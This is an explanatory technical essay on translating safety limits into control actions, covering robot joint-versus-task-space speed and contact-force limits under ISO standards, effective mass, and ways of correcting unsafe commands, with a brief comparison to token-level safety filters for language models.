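# Safety limits stated in one space and enforced in another: robot commands and language-model tokens

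## What does it mean for a safety limit and an agent's actions to be in different spaces?

Safety limits on machines usually concern what happens in the world, such as the speed of a robot's hand or the content of a chatbot's reply. But the controller works in different units, sending target angles to motors or picking the next fragment of a word. Someone therefore has to translate the limit into those units, and how well the limit protects people depends on how good that translation is.

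Industrial robots are a simple example. When a technician stands inside the fence to teach a robot its task, the robot must move slowly enough for the technician to get out of the way. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, sets the limit at 250 millimetres per second. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the international standard ISO 10218-2:2025 requires a reduced-speed function with the same limit. The standard has been harmonised under EU machinery law since September 2026.

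Suppose an arm has one turning shoulder joint, and its controller sends a new target angle ten times a second. If the next target is 3 degrees ahead of the current angle and the arm is stretched out with the hand 1 metre from the shoulder, the hand moves about 52 millimetres in a tenth of a second. That is roughly 520 mm/s, about twice the limit. With the arm folded so that the hand is 0.4 metres from the shoulder, the same command moves the hand at about 210 mm/s, which is within the limit. To keep the stretched arm within the limit, a safety mechanism has to reduce the target to about 1.4 degrees ahead. The mechanism can only change angles, and the change it needs to make depends on how far the arm is extended.

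### Terms and the general filter

The policy, a rule or trained model that chooses an action from what the agent observes, proposes the target angle. Its action space is the set of commands it can output, here target angles. The constraint space contains the quantities the limit applies to, here hand speed. Roboticists call these two descriptions of an arm joint space, which uses its joint angles, and task space, which uses the position and motion of its hand or tool.

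For an arm with several joints, the link between the two is a matrix called the Jacobian, which depends on posture. If q is the list of joint angles and q̇ the list of joint velocities, then

hand velocity = J(q) q̇

Each column of J(q) is the hand's velocity when one joint turns at unit speed and the others stay still. In the one-joint example, the matrix is just the distance between shoulder and hand. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) describe the usual situation in *VLPSA*, where engineers naturally write safety specifications for robot arms in task space, but the command is a joint velocity.

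A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes or blocks any action that would break the limit. Most of the filters in this literature are versions of one formula. Let x be the current state, u₀ the action the policy proposes, and f the map from state and action to the limited quantity. Let g measure how far that quantity is over the limit, so that g ≤ 0 means "within the limit". The filter then outputs

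u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u₀‖², subject to g(f(x, u)) ≤ 0

The filter picks the allowed action closest to the proposed one. If the proposed action is already within the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. For the stretched arm, u is the target angle, f turns it into a hand speed, g subtracts 250 mm/s, and the filter returns the 1.4-degree target. Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one is called projection, and which action is nearest depends on the distance measure chosen. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, write the same filter with g and f combined into a single function of state and action. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, places the filter between a language model that issues commands and the hardware that carries them out.

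A speed cap applies to what the command does right now. Many other limits concern where the robot is, for instance that the arm must not touch a person, and a filter that acts only at the moment of contact acts too late. The standard tool here is the control barrier function: a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the unsafe region. The filter then enforces

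dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that grows with h and equals zero when h does. The condition caps how fast the safety margin may shrink, and the cap tightens as the margin gets smaller. Suppose h is the distance in centimetres to a glass and α(h) is 2h per second. At 10 centimetres the hand may approach at up to 20 cm/s, at 1 centimetre it may approach at 2 cm/s, and at the glass it may not approach at all. Moving sideways or away costs nothing. If h is somehow already negative, the right-hand side turns positive and the condition forces the hand to back off.

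The barrier h also converts a limit on distance into a linear inequality in joint velocities. When the obstacle stands still, by the chain rule, dh/dt equals the gradient of h (the direction in which the margin grows fastest) multiplied by J(q) q̇, which is linear in q̇. Under such inequalities, a computer can find the allowed command closest to the requested one many times a second. Wilkinson and colleagues build h from depth-camera data by solving an equation whose solution is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. Their guarantee holds only if the motors follow the commanded velocities closely and the cameras do not underestimate the obstacles.

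### Five ways the map can cause trouble

The optimisation is routine. Most of the difficulty is in f, the map from actions to the limited quantity, and f can go wrong in at least five ways.

- It changes with posture. The 3-degree command above is legal with the arm folded and illegal with it stretched. A fixed cap on joint speed would have to suit the worst posture, and would slow the robot down in all the others.
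- It is many-to-one. The arm in *VLPSA* takes seven joint velocities, while the motion of a hand has only six components (three for position, three for rotation). Many different joint commands therefore give the same hand motion, and a limit on the hand does not settle which of them the robot should use.
- Its effect comes later than the command. A cart 10 centimetres from a wall and moving at 1 m/s has not hit anything. But if its brakes can only take off 2 m/s every second, it needs 25 centimetres to stop. Zhang and colleagues separate states that are safe at the moment from states in which some course of action stays safe for good. They also point out that when no safe action is left, "the nearest safe action" does not exist and the formula above has no answer.
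- It covers only part of the system. A hand can be slow while the elbow swings fast. Epson's *Safety Limited Speed (SLS) for a 6-Axis Manipulator* lists ten monitored speeds, and in one mode the 250 mm/s limit applies to three of the joints as well as the tool. The wording of the ISO standard is broad too: a user who quotes it in *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a thread on a robot maker's forum, gives the limit as applying to "accessible moving parts". VLSA, an earlier filter for learned robot policies, prevented collisions of the hand only, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out.
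- Nobody can write it down. A collision checker can return yes or no for any single posture of an arm, yet there may be no formula for the whole set of collision-free postures. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, take exactly this case as their starting point.

These can combine. An arm carrying a long tool near a person has at least the first four problems at once.

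### Policies that output whole stretches of motion

In the examples so far, the policy sends one command at a time. Many current robot policies instead output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions generated together. This is common in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In Wilkinson and colleagues' setup, the model runs more slowly than the robot's control loop, and the robot works through each chunk without new output from the model until the next chunk arrives. Because a person can step into the workspace mid-chunk, Wilkinson and colleagues treat the chunk as a path to follow and filter the individual joint velocities at the control loop's faster rate.

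How a limit is translated depends on what a chunk contains. In the experiments of *ActSafeGuard* (2026), a two-armed robot receives 14 numbers per step, 12 of them absolute joint positions and two for the grippers. The action contains no velocities, so a speed limit has to become a bound on how far each joint may move between steps. This bound limits joint speed, and limiting hand speed would require the Jacobian again.

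Many VLAs generate their chunks by flow matching. The policy starts from random noise, and a trained network turns it step by step into a chunk of motion (diffusion policies work similarly). Different noise gives a different chunk, so the policy represents a spread of possible motions, some much more likely than others. If there is an obstacle, one cluster of motions may pass it on the left and another on the right, with almost none in between.

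A corrected action should therefore be plausible as well as safe. In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) call an action plausible if it remains likely under the policy. Their example is a robot that has to open a drawer with a wine glass beside it, when no glass appeared in its training demonstrations. The safe set is every action that does not touch the glass. Projection onto the safe set gives a motion that misses the glass but may also miss the drawer handle, because the projection does not use the policy, which contains what the robot learned about drawers.

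Step-by-step generation also offers more places to put a filter. Ma and colleagues filter during generation. They start from a posture that passes the collision check, search along each refinement the network proposes, and cut it off where the check first fails. This shortens the proposed change but keeps its direction, so the result is generally not the nearest safe action. For humanoids that imitate a reference motion, *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes filters on both the reference motion going into the policy and the joint commands coming out.

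### From joint angles to tokens

A language model also has an action space. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is usually a word fragment), and one token is added to the end of the text. The limits people care about, such as "this reply must be valid code" or "this reply must not be harmful", apply to the whole reply.

Both fit the formula if x is the prompt plus the text so far, u is the next token, and f(x, u) is the reply that results. For valid code, g is 0 if a parser accepts the reply and 1 if it does not. For harm, g might be the score from a trained classifier minus some threshold. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats text generation as a dynamical system whose state grows by one token per step, and uses learned safety classifiers as barrier functions. It edits the model's internal activations rather than its tokens, which adds another space.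 Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, require the text to stay a set distance inside the toxicity limit, since an ordinary barrier lets it come arbitrarily close to that limit. They have simulated this only on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

The comparison between robot commands and tokens is imperfect. A filter can reduce a joint's turn from 3 degrees to 1.4, but it can't scale down a token, so token filters mostly forbid some tokens and let the model choose from the rest. A bigger problem is that the reply resulting from a token also depends on all the tokens the model has yet to write. A robot command often takes effect within a fraction of a second, while a token's effect may not be clear until the answer is finished.

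The other four problems also occur with language-model tokens. Whether a token is harmful depends on its context, much as whether a joint command is legal depends on the robot's posture. The same meaning can be worded in countless ways. A parser checks a program's grammar but not what the program does when run. And there is no formula for "harmful", only classifiers and human judgement, which are less reliable than a collision checker.

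### Enforcement in task, joint and policy space

Roboticists have already sorted safety methods by space. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys learning methods for jobs such as grinding, insertion and massage, where the robot has to stay in contact with something and limits on contact force matter as much as limits on motion. It separates enforcement in task space, joint space and policy space. The current version adds a combined category for methods that work in both task and joint space.

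| Where the limit applies | What the method constrains | What it can promise | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task space | Hand motion, contact force, permitted region | Firm limits at the hand, if the model and sensors are accurate | Joint positions the arm cannot reach; self-collision |
| Joint space | Joint angles, speeds and torques; self-collision | Protection of the robot's own joints and motors | Too much pressure where the tool meets the world |
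| Task and joint space together | Both sets of quantities | Bounds on both | Conflicts between the two control loops |
| Policy space | Expected cost of unsafe behaviour, mostly during training | Safety on average | Violations at a given instant; unfamiliar situations |

The weakness of the second row, in the survey's words, is that "safe joints do not imply safe interaction". Every joint can be within its speed and torque limits while the tool presses too hard on someone's back. Conversely, a hand path that looks harmless can require a joint to bend beyond its range.

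Policy space is a different kind of space from the other two. Joint angles and contact forces are physical quantities that a filter can check at every step. Training a policy to keep its average safety cost low provides no such check, so the survey concludes that these methods need a low-level backup. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixing the two kinds of space by sorting mechanisms by whether they act while the robot plans, while the policy generates an action, or during execution.

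The survey's scheme also assigns each method a single space, the one in which its constraints are defined. For many filters, this leaves out the different space in which the filter acts. The barrier in *VLPSA* is a function of positions in the room, which puts it in task space, but the filter changes seven joint velocities.

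## How does a limit on speed or contact force become a limit on joint commands?

Converting a hand-speed limit into a joint-speed limit requires only the arm's geometry. For an arm that turns about a single joint at its base, the highest safe joint speed is the hand-speed limit divided by the distance from joint to hand. Under the 0.25 m/s limit, the joint may turn at up to 0.83 rad/s (about 48 degrees per second) when the hand is 0.3 metres away, but only 0.28 rad/s when it is 0.9 metres away.

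In an arm with more joints, no joint has a limit of its own, because the shoulder may turn faster when the elbow turns the other way. The controller has to use the Jacobian to check all the joint velocities together, and repeat the check as the posture changes.

A force limit is harder to turn into joint commands than a speed limit, because contact force can't be measured until the robot touches someone. By the time a sensor reads 300 newtons, the person has already been hit that hard. So engineers start with the force a body part can take, calculate the highest speed at which the robot may hit it, and use that speed to limit the joint commands. The usual method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work next to people.

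### From force to speed

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of these limits, derives the method from a simple model of a collision. The robot is a single mass m_R moving at speed v. The body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k.

The spring presses hardest when it is most compressed, which happens when both masses are moving at the same speed v*. Momentum before and after is equal:

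m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*

At that moment the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it. The missing energy is in the tissue:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring that presses with force F stores F²/2k of energy. Setting F to the highest permitted force, F_max, and solving for v gives the speed limit:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

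Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the body values from the specification. For the chest they are 140 N, 25,000 N/m and 40 kg. The specification doubles the force limit for impacts shorter than half a second, except at the skull, forehead and face, so a brief blow to the chest may reach 280 N. If m_R is 5 kg, μ is 4.4 kg and the robot may arrive at 0.84 m/s. If m_R is 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the limit drops to 0.63 m/s. The same calculation for a hand and a face gives quite different results:

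| Body part | F_max, brief impact | k | m_H | v_max if m_R = 5 kg | v_max if m_R = 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 25,000 N/m | 40 kg | 0.84 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.6 kg | 1.40 m/s | 1.36 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75,000 N/m | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

Doubling the robot's mass hardly changes the speed limit for contact with the hand, because the hand is so light that the robot pushes it aside either way. In Zanella and colleagues' formula, the limit falls with the square root of tissue stiffness, k, so tissue four times as stiff halves the permitted speed, although they describe the limit as inversely dependent on k.

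Researchers disagree about how cautious the formula is. The specification derives it by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) call this assumption highly conservative because real impacts fall between elastic and inelastic. Zanella and colleagues answer that bouncing is irrelevant because it happens after the tissue has reached its greatest compression. Their derivation supports this, since it gives the same formula without considering what happens afterwards.

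The body values are less certain than the algebra. They come largely from a study that measured when slow, steady pressure began to hurt at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. The force limits also assume a small contact area, nominally 1 square centimetre. According to Zanella and colleagues, the permitted speed rises in proportion to the area, so a broad padded surface may move faster than the table suggests, and a narrow tool must move more slowly.

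### When the person cannot move away

The formula assumes that the impact can push the body part back. If a table behind the body part stops it from moving, the robot's whole kinetic energy may go into the tissue. In the model, m_H is then infinite, so μ equals m_R. The undoubled force limit also applies, since the pressing may go on for some time.

For a 5 kg robot, the speed limit is 0.40 m/s when the person's chest is trapped, compared with 0.84 m/s when it is free to move. For a trapped hand, the limit drops from 1.40 m/s to 0.23 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but doesn't change the masses in the formula, so it would still permit 0.70 m/s for the hand. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk of clamping, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

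*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even under a general speed limit of 250 mm/s. By the formula, a robot with an m_R of 20 kg that traps someone's chest at that speed presses with about 177 N, which is above the 140 N limit. For the smallest class of robots, the draft revision of the industrial robot standard combined caps of 10 kg on total mass, 50 N on force and 250 mm/s on speed, according to KANBrief (2023), a German newsletter on workplace safety standards.

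In February 2025, the new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, took over most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The contact limits are now in its Annex M, unchanged according to Zanella and colleagues. The contents list in ISO (2025) marks the annex "informative", which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements of its own. The standard also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. This fits the physics, since the same arm speed may be acceptable beside an open space but too fast beside a wall.

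### Effective mass

The m_R in the formula measures how much the robot resists a push at a particular point and in a particular direction, which differs from the robot's weight. A door, for example, always weighs the same, but it swings easily if someone pushes at the handle and much less easily if they push close to the hinges. If they push on its edge, straight towards the hinges, it doesn't move at all.

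For a robot arm, the calculation starts with how a push of 1 newton affects the joints. The push has direction n, and J is the Jacobian at the point of contact.

1. The push produces joint torques Jᵀn.
2. The torques accelerate the joints by M⁻¹Jᵀn, where M is the matrix of the arm's inertia as its joints experience it.
3. The joints accelerate the contact point, and the part of this acceleration along n is nᵀJM⁻¹Jᵀn.

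Mass is force divided by acceleration, so the effective mass is

m_R = 1 / (nᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ n)

An arm's effective mass depends on its posture (which changes J and M), the direction of contact (n), and which link makes contact (which also changes J).

The last step back to joint commands uses the Jacobian again. The speed of the contact point along n must stay below the limit:

nᵀ J(q) q̇ ≤ F_max / √(μk)

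For a given posture, contact point and direction, the right-hand side is a fixed number and the left-hand side is linear in the joint velocities. A filter can therefore handle a force limit the same way as a speed limit, though it still has to choose among the commands that satisfy the limit.

Speed and force limits can restrict an arm differently. Take a rigid arm on one joint with an inertia of 2 kg·m². Its effective mass is 2.5 kg at 0.9 metres from the joint and 22 kg at 0.3 metres, but the inner point moves at a third of the speed. If the arm traps someone's chest, these two effects cancel exactly, and the force limit lets the joint turn at up to 0.63 rad/s whichever point makes contact. The 0.25 m/s speed limit, by contrast, would let the joint turn three times as fast if it applied only to the inner point rather than the outer one. With more joints, the effects no longer cancel exactly,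 because folding the arm changes its inertia.

Motors can add a lot to an arm's effective mass. If a motor is geared to spin N times faster than the joint it drives, its inertia at the joint is multiplied by N². Morgan, Xie and colleagues calculated in *AthenaZero* (2026) that this more than doubles the effective mass of highly geared commercial arms. They tested the theory by swinging a 1 kg pendulum sideways into the wrist of a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm. The wrist reacted like a mass of 3.3 kg, against a predicted 3.6 kg. Their own low-geared robot reacted like a mass of 0.83 kg, against a predicted 0.78 kg. Both measurements agree well with the theory, but each robot was tested in only one posture.

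Effective masses in use can be much higher. Park, Bronars and Agrawal (2026), in *When Robots Outweigh Objects*, examined public datasets of simulated robot demonstrations and found mean effective masses of 6 to 16 kg at contact. In their own simulations, raising the work surface by 40 centimetres reduced the same arm's effective mass for horizontal pushes because the arm reached the task in a different posture.

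Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead try to lower the effective mass through control. Their controller makes the robot react to a push as if it were lighter, so the formula allows a higher speed. Morgan and colleagues object that a controller can react only after it has measured a contact force, so the first impact depends on the robot's physical inertia. A speed limit based on the simulated lower mass could therefore be too high for the first impact.

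### Half the robot's mass

The standard offers a shortcut that needs neither posture nor direction: add half the mass of the robot's moving parts to the mass of the payload. This is useful because the full calculation needs an accurate inertia matrix, which Benzi and colleagues note is not always available.

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much the shortcut lowers the speed limit for a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm for which half the moving mass is about 5.5 kg. They placed the hand at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its workspace and calculated the effective mass in 20 directions at each point. The table gives the average speed limit based on these effective masses, then the share of that speed still allowed under cruder assumptions.

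| Body part | Average limit with effective mass, person free to recoil | Half-mass shortcut | Half-mass, body part trapped | Half-mass, trapped, and any contact might be with the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back and shoulders | 1.77 m/s | 57% | 27% | 6% |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 m/s | 78% | 20% | 6% |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 70% | 47% | – |

The shortcut alone reduces the speed for these body parts by between a fifth and almost half. Not knowing what the robot might hit reduces it far more. Without a camera system that can distinguish a shoulder from a face, or a free arm from a trapped one, the robot has to move at about 0.1 m/s everywhere.

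However, the first column is an average over postures and directions, and a robot that always moved at that limit would be too fast in many of them. The shortcut also lets the robot move too fast where the true effective mass is above half the robot's mass, and Zanella and colleagues call such configurations potentially unsafe. Replacing the shortcut with the full formula would make the robot faster in most configurations and slower in some.

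### Collision thresholds on a UR10e

In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2026) applied effective mass to a real arm, a six-joint industrial UR10e covered with touch-sensitive pads. During a mock pick-and-place task, the arm bumped into three hanging buckets of stones, 5.6 kg each, and pressed on a force-measuring device fixed to a table. The buckets represented a person's arm that can swing away, and the device represented a trapped body part.

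When a pad registered a touch, the controller ran the collision formula in reverse. It took the speed of the link and estimated the force, then stopped the robot for one second if the estimate was above 280 N for a bucket or 140 N for the device. Rustler and colleagues compared three rules:

- stop at every touch, as factories commonly do;
- estimate the force from half the mass of the links between the base and the point of contact;
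- estimate it from the effective mass.

At 600 mm/s the task took 14.5 seconds with about 8 stops under the factory rule, 10 seconds with about 6 stops using the half-mass estimate, and 8 seconds with about 4 stops using effective mass. At 400 mm/s it took 21 seconds under the factory rule and 6.3 seconds with either estimate. Most of the time saved therefore came from using either force estimate instead of the factory rule, and effective mass brought a further gain only at the higher speed. In simulations of a different arm, a KUKA, effective mass led to more stops than the half-mass estimate at lower speeds. Rustler and colleagues take this as a sign that the half-mass estimate can be too low.

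These thresholds take effect after contact. The robot took a median of 0.22 seconds to stop, and the first peak of force had probably passed by then. Keeping that peak within the limit requires the robot to move more slowly before contact, as Rustler and colleagues say.

The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on speed. In 60 impacts on the measuring device at 400 mm/s, the average force was 98 N, or about 117 N after correcting for an added layer of foam. The effective-mass estimate was 175 N, so it was conservative on average. But the corrected forces had a standard deviation of 53 N, so some individual impacts probably exceeded the 140 N limit.

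For the buckets, Rustler and colleagues inferred the force from how far a bucket swung. At 600 mm/s, assuming the contact lasted 20 milliseconds, they got 198 N, which they compared with an estimate of 280 N. But the swing gives the average force during contact, and the limit applies to the peak. In a spring-like contact the peak is about 1.6 times the average, or about 310 N here. If the contact lasted 30 milliseconds, the peak would be about 207 N, so the result depends on a duration that their camera could not resolve.

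They also write that the standard's formula would limit the UR10e to 130 mm/s for a trapped body part and 260 mm/s for a free one, and that it therefore hugely overestimates the forces. The formula gives those speeds only if the body part cannot move in either case. If the body part has the 5.6 kg mass they use elsewhere, the limits are about 250 and 510 mm/s. The standard's method still limits the robot to slower speeds than necessary in many postures, but the difference is smaller than they suggest.

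### What a fixed joint-speed cap costs

A factory could avoid this calculation by giving each joint one maximum speed. For the one-joint arm at the start of this section, a cap of 0.28 rad/s is safe at full reach. But when the hand is 0.3 metres from the joint, that cap limits it to 0.08 m/s, a third of the allowed speed, so every movement in that posture takes three times as long as necessary.

Setting the cap for an average reach of 0.6 metres raises it to 0.42 rad/s, but at full reach the hand can then move at 0.375 m/s, 50% above the limit. Force limits involve the same tradeoff. If engineers choose a hand speed of 0.84 m/s because the effective mass is usually 5 kg, and the robot hits a person's chest in a posture where the effective mass is 10 kg, the force is about 375 N instead of 280 N. Choosing 0.63 m/s avoids this but makes the robot a quarter slower than necessary in the lighter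 posture.

Recalculating the limit as the arm moves avoids both problems, and Rustler and colleagues needed less than a millisecond per link to do it. But the model is hard to keep accurate. If the gripper picks up a heavy part that the model does not include, the calculated mass is too low and the speed limit is too high.

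## What is lost when an unsafe command is moved to the nearest safe one?

A filter usually sends the motors the safe joint command nearest to the policy's command. But a small change at the joints can cause a large change at the hand, and vice versa, so which safe command is nearest depends on whether distance is measured at the joints or at the hand.

An arm with two joints is enough to show this. Both links are 0.5 metres long. The first lies horizontally and the second points straight up from its end, so the shoulder is at 0° and the elbow at 90°. In this posture

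J = [[−0.5, −0.5], [0.5, 0]]

The top row gives the hand's velocity to the right and the bottom row its velocity upwards. Turning the shoulder at 1 rad/s moves the hand at 0.5 m/s both left and up. Turning the elbow at 1 rad/s moves the hand left at 0.5 m/s. If the policy outputs (1, −1) rad/s, the sideways motions cancel and the hand moves straight up at 0.5 m/s.

Now suppose the elbow may turn at no more than 0.5 rad/s. Reducing only the elbow's speed to that limit gives (1, −0.5). The hand then moves at (−0.25, 0.5) m/s, which is 27° off course. Its speed also rises to 0.56 m/s, because the elbow now cancels less of the shoulder's motion. If an earlier filter had limited the hand to 0.5 m/s, the hand now exceeds that limit. Halving both joint speeds instead gives (0.5, −0.5), and the hand still goes straight up, at 0.25 m/s.

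A limit on the hand causes a different problem. Drop the elbow limit and cap the upward hand speed at 0.25 m/s. Only the shoulder contributes to upward speed in this posture, so the shoulder has to slow to 0.5 rad/s and the elbow may do anything. Two commands now have a claim to be the nearest safe one:

| Command (shoulder, elbow) | Hand velocity (right, up) | Change at the joints | Change at the hand |
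|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −1) rad/s | (0.25, 0.25) m/s | 0.50 rad/s | 0.35 m/s |
| (0.5, −0.5) rad/s | (0, 0.25) m/s | 0.71 rad/s | 0.25 m/s |

The safe command nearest in joint space adds 0.25 m/s of unrequested sideways motion, while the one nearest in task space adds none. Both satisfy the limit, so a test that only counts violations gives them the same score.

### Clipping, projecting and shortening

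Most corrections in this literature are one of three operations.

- Clipping cuts each coordinate to its own limit. It preserves every coordinate that was already legal, but it changes the proportions between them. It only works when each limit concerns one coordinate.
- Projection keeps the total change as small as possible under the chosen distance, and it can handle limits that involve several joints at once.
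- Shortening multiplies the whole command by a factor s between 0 and 1. It preserves direction at the joints and at the hand alike, because J(s q̇) = s J q̇. It needs no distance measure.

When each joint has its own limit, clipping a command is the same as projecting it in joint space. For example, (1, −0.5) is the closest command to (1, −1) that respects the elbow limit.

Shortening also slows motion that was already within the limit, even though it looks best in the example so far. Suppose the policy commands the hand to move at (0.3, 0.5) m/s, sideways and upward, under the 0.25 m/s cap on upward speed. Projection in task space gives (0.3, 0.25), which keeps the full sideways speed but points 19° lower. Shortening gives (0.15, 0.25). If the hand has reached a ceiling and may not rise at all, projection still allows it to move sideways at 0.3 m/s, while shortening stops it. Shortening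 also relies on standing still being safe, which it may not be if someone is walking into the arm.

Control engineers knew about the direction problem well before it arose in learned policies. *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators* (Kapasouris, Athans and Stein, 1988) points out that each actuator reaches its limit independently of the others, which changes the direction of the combined command. This is worse than the slower response an engineer would expect from weak actuators. The paper's remedy, simulated on a model of a fighter aircraft, holds back the reference signal so that no actuator reaches its limit.

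In *Coping with Joint Velocity Limits in First-Order Inverse Kinematics Algorithms*, Chiacchio and Chiaverini (1994) slowed the robot hand's whole trajectory whenever a joint hit its speed limit, so that the hand stayed on its path. In *A new on-line algorithm for inverse kinematics of robot manipulators*, Antonelli, Chiaverini and Fusco (2003) pursued the same goal under limits on joint acceleration as well.

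An arm with spare joints can often stay within its limits without slowing the hand. The method in *Control of Redundant Robots under Hard Joint Constraints* (Flacco, De Luca and Khatib, 2015) sets the joint furthest over its limit to the highest allowed speed, then recalculates the other joints' speeds to supply the missing hand motion. It repeats this for the next joint that is over its limit. It slows the hand only when the remaining joints can't produce the motion.

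Flacco and colleagues compared this with simpler corrections on a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm, whose hand had to trace a hexagon three times. Only the position of the hand mattered, so the arm had four joints to spare. These are the results at the highest speed they tried:

| Correction | Average error in hand direction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| None (imaginary arm without limits) | 0° | 2.2 s |
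| Clipping | 13° | 4.9 s |
| Projection in task space | 4.6° | 6.1 s |
| Shortening | 3.5° | 7.7 s |
| Using the spare joints, then shortening | 0° | 4.6 s |

Plain shortening checks only speeds, so it still left an error when a joint reached the end of its range. For the same reason, at a tenth of the speed, clipping was slightly more accurate than shortening (2.2° against 3.2°). Using the spare joints was the most accurate and the fastest correction, but a two-joint arm that has to control its hand in two directions has no spare joints.

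Two later versions of the algorithm add limits on the hand. The version in *Motion Control of Redundant Robots with Generalised Inequality Constraints* (2021) treats both joint and hand limits as hard constraints, and shortens the command only when nothing else works. *Kinematic Control of Redundant Robots* (2022) includes a case where shortening the command doesn't help, because the path itself crosses a limit on the hand's position. The controller held the hand at the limit in that direction and kept following the path in the other two.

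### Corrections to learned policies

The evidence from learned policies is harder to interpret. *ActSafeGuard* compares projection, clipping and shortening on two robot policies: π0.5, a VLA, and Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video alongside actions. Each policy attempted four tasks, such as hanging up a mug, 100 times under each set of limits. The table averages the success rates under position limits and under combined position and speed limits, because the Fast-WAM figures for these two conditions are swapped between the paper's summary and its detailed results.

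| Policy | No filter | Projection | Clipping | Shortening, also used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.3% | 75.5% | 77.0% | 80.9% |
| Fast-WAM | 83.3% | 75.9% | 80.6% | 82.5% |

Clipping and projection are the same operation for the position limits, because these limits give each joint its own range. The projection applies it at every step of the generation process, while the clipping applies it once, to the finished chunk. On Fast-WAM, applying it at every step seems to have lowered performance by about five percentage points. On π0.5, the difference is small enough to be chance.

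The result for shortening has its own confound, because that policy also trained with the filter in place. The filter shortens a step in the generation of the chunk, so preserving that step's direction does not keep the robot's hand on a straight line. The experiment is good evidence that a hard joint limit need not reduce task success much. It doesn't show which correction is best, and it includes no projection that measures distance at the hand.

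### Weights and units

A filter can measure distance at the hand while still editing joint velocities. It only needs a weighted distance:

‖u − u₀‖²_W = (u − u₀)ᵀ W (u − u₀)

If W is the identity matrix, this is ordinary distance in joint space. If W = JᵀJ, it is the squared change in hand velocity. For a single limit of the form aᵀu ≤ b, the nearest command to an unsafe u₀ is

u* = u₀ − W⁻¹a · (aᵀu₀ − b) / (aᵀW⁻¹a)

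The correction points along W⁻¹a. For the cap on upward speed, a is (0.5, 0). If W is the identity matrix, the correction changes only the shoulder command. If W is JᵀJ, W⁻¹a is (2, −2), so the two joint commands change by the same amount in opposite directions and the hand stays on its line.

Giving each joint its own weight makes no difference in this example. The limit concerns only the shoulder, so the filter leaves the elbow command unchanged, however small the elbow's weight. The weights have to include the off-diagonal terms of JᵀJ, which describe how the joints combine at the hand.

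On a seven-joint arm, distance at the hand has the opposite weakness. Some joint motions leave the hand still, so they cost nothing under this measure, and the elbow can wander. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, illustrate both failures with an arm whose hand is at the edge of the safe region while its goal moves further outside. Distance in joint space spoils the hand's tracking, and distance at the hand alone causes needless joint motion. They therefore add the two together:

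‖W_j N(q̇ − q̇₀)‖² + ‖W_o J(q̇ − q̇₀)‖²

Here q̇₀ is the proposed joint velocity, and the matrix N keeps only the part of a joint motion that leaves the hand still. In simulation, the filter enforced 168 limits simultaneously, more than 1,000 times a second. For robots that take torque commands, the filter measures the change in acceleration, because the same change in torque accelerates a light link much more than a heavy one.

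*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the limits while converting a hand command into joint commands. A filter applied after this conversion, as in *Dexterous Control of an 11-DOF Redundant Robot for CT-Guided Needle Insertion* (2025), keeps the joints within their bounds but can push the needle off its intended motion unless the optimisation also penalises error at the needle.

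Any distance that adds unlike quantities also depends on their units. Suppose a turning joint with a 0.5-metre lever and a sliding rail both move a robot's hand forward, and the hand has to slow by 0.1 m/s. With the rail's speed in metres per second, the nearest safe command takes 80% of this reduction from the rail and 20% from the joint. With the rail's speed in millimetres per second, 1 m/s counts as 1,000 units, and the nearest safe command for the same robot and limit takes almost all of the reduction from the joint.

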